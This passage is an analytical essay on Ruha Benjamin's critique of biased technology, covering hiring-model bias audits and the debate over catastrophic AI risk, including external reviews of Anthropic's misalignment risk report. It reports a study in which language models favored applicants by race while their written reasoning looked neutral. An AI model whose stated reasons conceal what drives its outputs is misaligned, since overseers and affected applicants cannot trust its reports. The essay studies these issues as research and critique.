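One defense is that the critics want an engineering audit, which Benjamin did not set out to write. In *The New Jim Code*, she calls her work a "field guide" and a "conceptual toolkit." She defends her use of thin description by writing that "thinness is not an analytic failure," and adds that changes in technology may require people to completely rethink what they know about coded inequity. Luchs accepts that this was a deliberate choice but doubts that it was the most productive one.

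The defense is a good answer to the complaint that the book contains too little engineering. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that the categories overlap, since a field guide should help people tell one thing from another. Benjamin could reply that she cares more about what the cases share, but then the four forms matter less than their use in the chapter titles suggests.

Benjamin also argues that a technical explanation can leave out the decision that matters most. Some automatic soap dispensers do not respond to dark skin because they detect reflected near-infrared light, and skin with more melanin absorbs more of it. In a passage that The Nation quotes, Benjamin points out that this does not explain why the company chose that sensor, whether alternatives existed, or how the problem got through testing. The hospital study supports her, because the software did its task well and the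 fault lay in the choice of what to predict. Still, asking why a company chose a sensor only begins an explanation, and finishing it would require interviewing the engineers or reading the test records.

Longworth suggests that the book's major contribution may be to bring these ideas to a broader audience. Reaching such an audience is a reasonable standard for a book that universities assigned to first-year students. Readers who learn to ask what a "risk score" predicts have learned something useful, even if they cannot answer the question alone.

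### Whether every fix is suspect

Benjamin writes in *The New Jim Code* that "the road to inequity is paved with technical fixes," but her later remarks suggest that she would not reject every such fix. In an interview that Hendrix (2024) published as *Imagining 2025 and Beyond with Dr. Ruha Benjamin*, she praised researchers who were building a model to predict pain. Doctors tend to underestimate the pain of Black patients, so a model trained on doctors' reports would learn to do the same. The team trained it on patients' own reports instead, and Benjamin said the predictions were both more accurate and less biased.

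She did not name the team, but her description closely resembles a 2021 study in *Nature Medicine* by Emma Pierson and colleagues, including Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan from the hospital study. They trained a neural network to predict from knee X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than how severe a radiologist would rate their arthritis. Radiologists' standard grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent, which suggests that the X-rays showed causes of pain that the standard grades missed.

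Her praise shows that she doesn't treat every technical fix as suspect. CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers* is consistent with this. It reports a talk in which she said that technologies can be improved but are not the ultimate solution to structural racism. But her praise doesn't show that her four forms can separate good fixes from bad ones in advance. A tool that promises less biased medicine could count as technological benevolence until someone checks the results.

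The interview contains a more usable rule than the four forms. Benjamin credits the team with turning from doctors to patients for knowledge. A developer can apply this by asking who produced the records that a model learns to predict, and how those people treated the group in question. These questions would have raised doubts about using medical spending to measure illness. They also raise doubts about the repaired hospital algorithm, because patients need to see a doctor to get a diagnosis, so counts of chronic conditions may still miss illness in people with poor access to care.

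### Language models and the direction of bias

Audits of hiring software are a harder test, because they differ on which group is at a disadvantage. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested language models that match résumés to job descriptions, changing only the names on the résumés. The models favored White-associated names in 85 percent of the tests. A reader of Benjamin would expect this result, and it fits Caliskan's earlier finding about names and pleasant words.

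Jiafu An and colleagues got a more mixed result in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that the differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points.

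*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports a bias in the other direction. When the researchers added realistic details to the task, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent. Any racial gaps favored Black candidates over White ones. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers found and neutralized the patterns of internal activity that corresponded to race and gender, which brought the gaps below 2.5 percent. All three studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are weak evidence about how current systems behave.

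Benjamin's definition does imply a direction of bias, since technology that reproduces existing inequities should disadvantage Black applicants, as employers did in the callback experiment. The 2024 audit and An and colleagues' results for Black men fit this prediction, but the third set of results contradicts it. A defender could say, and may well be right, that developers trained the models to avoid discrimination and overcorrected, which would make the result a failed technical fix. But if the New Jim Code covers both models that favor White applicants and models that favor Black applicants, it cannot predict which group a model will favor.

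Her claim about appearances holds up better. In the third study, the models treated applicants differently by race while their stated reasons looked neutral, which is a good argument for the independent audits she has asked for since 2019. But to predict which group an audit will find at a disadvantage, a researcher would need to know what the model learned from its original text, how later training changed it, and what the employer's instructions add. The New Jim Code gives a reason to investigate these factors but doesn't explain how they combine.

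## The dispute over catastrophic risk from AI

Benjamin does not trust the technology leaders who issue some of the best-known warnings about catastrophic risk from AI. Trust matters in this dispute because an audit cannot examine a catastrophe that has not happened, as it can examine whether hiring software favors one group of applicants. People who argue about catastrophic risk therefore have to rely much more on forecasts, and on forecasters they trust.

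In *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, an essay for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Benjamin (2024) recalls a talk she gave in 2016 on how new technologies reproduce inequality. A mathematician in the audience politely assured her that AI would eventually show people how to address such problems. Benjamin was struck by this faith in technology. Discussing the essay with Hendrix, she said that both the hype and the doom about AI had "a kind of religiosity".

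Benjamin thinks AI can be harmful. In the essay she mentions Lavender and the Gospel, targeting systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, and argues that such names make deadly inventions seem benevolent. But she rejects the idea that the people building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, should be the ones to save humanity from it.

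Benjamin makes four arguments in the essay and in her lectures and interviews, and each can be accepted without the others. She argues that warnings of doom give technology leaders authority, that predictions of doom and utopia share a mistaken view of technology, that visions of superior intelligence draw on eugenic ways of ranking people, and that the attention given to these predictions and visions hides harms already under way.

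Critics mostly respond to the wider camp rather than to Benjamin in particular. *Big bang, low bar*, for example, replies to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Its title sums up a common argument that when the possible damage is enormous, even a low probability deserves attention. This argument also applies to Benjamin's position, although the paper was not aimed at her.

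### Who gains from the warnings

Benjamin set out the argument about motives in the first of her 2025 Tanner Lectures at Harvard. The Nerd Reich's *‘We can call bullshit on their eugenic futures’* quotes her as saying that if "AI evangelists" can convince the public that AGI is "possible, imminent, dangerous," people might feel compelled to entrust their fate to the evangelists. She called hype and doom "two sides of the same Bitcoin." In the essay she extends the charge to AI safety, the work meant to prevent AI catastrophes, writing that its teams and principles are multiplying "in part to hoard power and resources." The phrase "in part" leaves room for people who do this work sincerely.

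Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, makes a similar argument in more detail. In Duran's (2026) interview, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said the technology billionaires' coded message is that AI will bring utopia if they control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the warnings to defense contracts and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share offerings.

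An AI company such as Anthropic has a commercial reason to exaggerate the risk from AI, so its claims should be checked against other sources, but its motives don't show how large the risk is. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine learning researchers, published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Researchers also have careers to protect, and they can be wrong, but they answered this survey before Anthropic existed, so they can't have been trying to benefit that company.

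In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Heads of AI companies signed it, which fits Benjamin's account well. In November 2026, however, the center organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company," as The Next Web reported in "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO." The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. An attack on a company shortly before its share offering is hard to explain as marketing for that company.

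The statement is weaker evidence about the danger itself. Its signers included accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so signing it does not show that someone fears extinction. Its main complaint, that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, is also close to Benjamin's.

Another problem with Gebru's version of the argument is that no decision a company makes about selling shares could count against her claim that its warnings are self-serving. She told Duran that the companies were "amping up this rhetoric" as their share offerings approached, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to go public. Benjamin makes the more modest claim that people who believe the warnings may hand over power.

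This suggests that the best defense of Benjamin is that she is asking who decides about AI and who benefits from it. According to the University of Rhode Island (2024), she told an audience there that people who don't see themselves as technical still need a say "as a citizen." If AGI is dangerous, that would be a reason for public control, and it would hardly follow that the companies creating the danger should manage it.

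The defense is an effective reply to anyone who thinks the laboratories should be in charge. But the public would still have to decide how strict the rules should be, and distrust of billionaires does not help them estimate the risk. Voters who put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten should accept far more burdensome restrictions than voters who put it at one in a million.

### Determinism and "ustopia"

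Benjamin objects to technological determinism in stories of both doom and salvation because, as she said in Rhode Island, they leave out the "humans behind the screen." Her alternative to dystopia and utopia is "ustopia," a word she borrows from the novelist Margaret Atwood, who used it for the idea that every utopia contains a hidden dystopia and vice versa. Benjamin emphasizes the "us." The Student Life's *From artificial intelligence to collective wisdom* quotes her as saying "the future is us," which she offered in place of "agonizing about a coming dystopia."

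Benjamin proposes a different kind of AI, "abundant imagination." Ong reports that in Singapore she described this as both unplugging from systems that spread false ideas of hierarchy and scarcity and protecting people's imagination from those who would diminish it. She wants to begin with education. Her description is vague, but her examples are more concrete. She told Hesselbein (2025) about digital platforms that their workers own and run, and told Hendrix about a project in which data workers research their own conditions. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Future doesn't have to be dystopian, says Ruha Benjamin*, she finds it hypocritical to call Mars colonies and superintelligence bold while dismissing free public transportation as impractical.

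Benjamin is right that the future of AI depends on human choices, but this does not make it safe. Nuclear weapons are an example from her own life. When she was 15, her family moved to the Marshall Islands, where she saw what American atomic testing had done to local communities. People chose to build nuclear weapons and chose whose islands to test them on, but the weapons could still kill hundreds of millions of people.

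Warnings about AI assume a system that is good at pursuing a goal its designers should not have given it, which does not require the system to have a will of its own. The hospital algorithm was a small-scale example, since it predicted costs accurately when the hospital needed to know who was sick. Many AI safety researchers worry about the same kind of mistake in systems that can act for themselves and are much harder to correct.

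Not everyone who warns of catastrophic risk from AI is a determinist. Anyone who calls for a pause in AI development, as an open letter did in 2023, assumes that people can stop it. Benjamin's criticism applies better to companies that excuse their choice to build AGI by saying that it is coming whatever they do, so they had better be the ones to build it.

### Eugenics and the ranking of intelligence

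Eugenics was a movement to "improve" the human population by controlling who had children, and its followers used supposed differences in intelligence to justify forced sterilization. Benjamin thinks its logic survives in Silicon Valley. The abstract in the Mahindra Humanities Center's *The Tanner Lectures with Ruha Benjamin* (2025) refers to a future in which intelligence is "quantified, fixed, and ranked," and to a "eugenic calculus" that sacrifices the weak so that the strong survive. She told Hendrix that people with a eugenic imagination rank groups and treat some people as more disposable than others. On this view, a billionaire who builds a bunker and expects everyone else to cope is treating them as more disposable.

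Her allies Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make more specific accusations. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, which advocates enhancing human beings with technology, and effective altruism, which tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said her main interest was the "eugenics angle of the whole AGI movement." Torres once belonged to another of the seven, longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Torres has cited Benjamin's work as a deep influence.

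Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent writers on AI catastrophe, of hiding a transhumanist agenda behind their concern about safety. It also lists Yudkowsky's failed predictions, such as one that nanotechnology would kill everyone by 2010. These failures are a better reason to doubt his forecasts than the alleged agenda, because they bear directly on his accuracy.

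Effective altruists can reply that an idea's origins are a poor test of its merit. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics," also pioneered the statistical study of correlation, and Karl Pearson, another eugenicist, developed it. Researchers now use those methods to detect racial discrimination, including in studies that Benjamin cites. Effective altruists can add that coercion and racial hierarchy made eugenics monstrous, and that a wish to prevent human extinction, which would kill the people eugenicists despised along with everyone else, involves neither.

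This reply rebuts the claim that fear of extinction is eugenic in itself. An AI could be dangerous because it is better than people at finding flaws in software, and saying so doesn't require ranking people by intelligence. But the reply is less convincing when the argument moves from predicting the future to deciding whose interests count. Some longtermists argue that a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving many people alive today, because so many people could live in the future. Poor people who need help now lose out in that calculation, and Benjamin has good reason to ask who agreed to it. Someone can reject the calculation and still want to prevent extinction for the sake of the eight billion people already alive.

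### Whether doom distracts people

Benjamin told Hesselbein that "the mundane forms of harm can get lost" when all the attention, both hype and doom, goes to AI. She had just mentioned homelessness and having to pay for health care, so her complaint covers more than the harms AI causes, and it could also apply to some discussions of biased software. In a 2023 article for *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made the more common, narrower argument that people should focus on the real harm AI causes over "end-of-humanity hype."

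In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested the narrower claim in three survey experiments, the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much those outcomes would matter.

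The headlines about catastrophic risk strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the first and third experiments. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophic ones, and thought the immediate harms more likely.

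One result did point toward distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after an adjustment for the large number of tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop, and its estimate was a rise of 0.11 points. Its published figures are hard to reconcile with a true drop of much more than 0.2 points.

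This is good evidence against the idea that people who read about extinction stop caring about bias. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes more broadly that the distraction claim "simply is not true." The experiments do not support that conclusion, because reading five headlines is different from following years of news coverage, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a legislature can debate two bills at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. To test that, researchers would have to track grants and legislative time and estimate where they would otherwise have gone.

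Even if concern about catastrophic risk does not distract from present harms, Benjamin could argue that known harms should come first. Someone arrested because of a faulty face match needs help now, and the remedy is fairly clear. This is a strong reason to act on present harms but a weaker reason to put off work on catastrophic risk, because some precautions are useless if they come late.

The two causes also share some remedies. In 2019, Benjamin held up as a model OpenAI's promise about AGI, which was to help a safety-conscious rival instead of racing it.

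### How dangerous current AI is

Benjamin's essay treats the arrival of AGI as something evangelists have to talk the public into. That view was easier to maintain in 2024 than it is now that AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In December 2026, Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. One of the company's internal models found the argument, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" Such abilities make it harder to dismiss talk of very capable AI as salesmanship, though they do not show that AI will escape human control.

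Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) looked at the danger more directly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They work with METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

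This review counts against the claim that current models are on the verge of killing everyone. It gives little reassurance about later models, because limited ability is a protection and developers are working hard to make models more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, again judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

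The way the October review was conducted supports Benjamin on a different point, her call for independent audits. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. Still, a company with a veto can stop the public from learning about a bad result. Someone who fears extinction has at least as much reason to want independent audits as someone who fears discrimination.

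"The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, accommodates both concerns. Narayanan co-wrote a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning. The three expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this will lead to superintelligence. But they argue that how fast AI affects society will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's abilities. Like Benjamin, they therefore focus on institutions, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks. Unlike her, they treat rapid progress as a fact to prepare for, regardless of who profits from announcing it.
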